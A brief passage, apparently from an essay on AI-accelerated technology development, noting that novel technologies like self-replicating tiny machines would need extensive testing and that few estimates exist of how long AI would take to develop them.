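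Completely new technology would need every kind of test. This includes the tiny machines that Davidson and Hadshar say might, at a later stage, copy themselves in days or weeks. Epoch AI notes that almost nobody has worked out how long AI would need to develop a particular technology of that kind. The only public example it cites is Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system, which still depends on an unproven battery catalyst.
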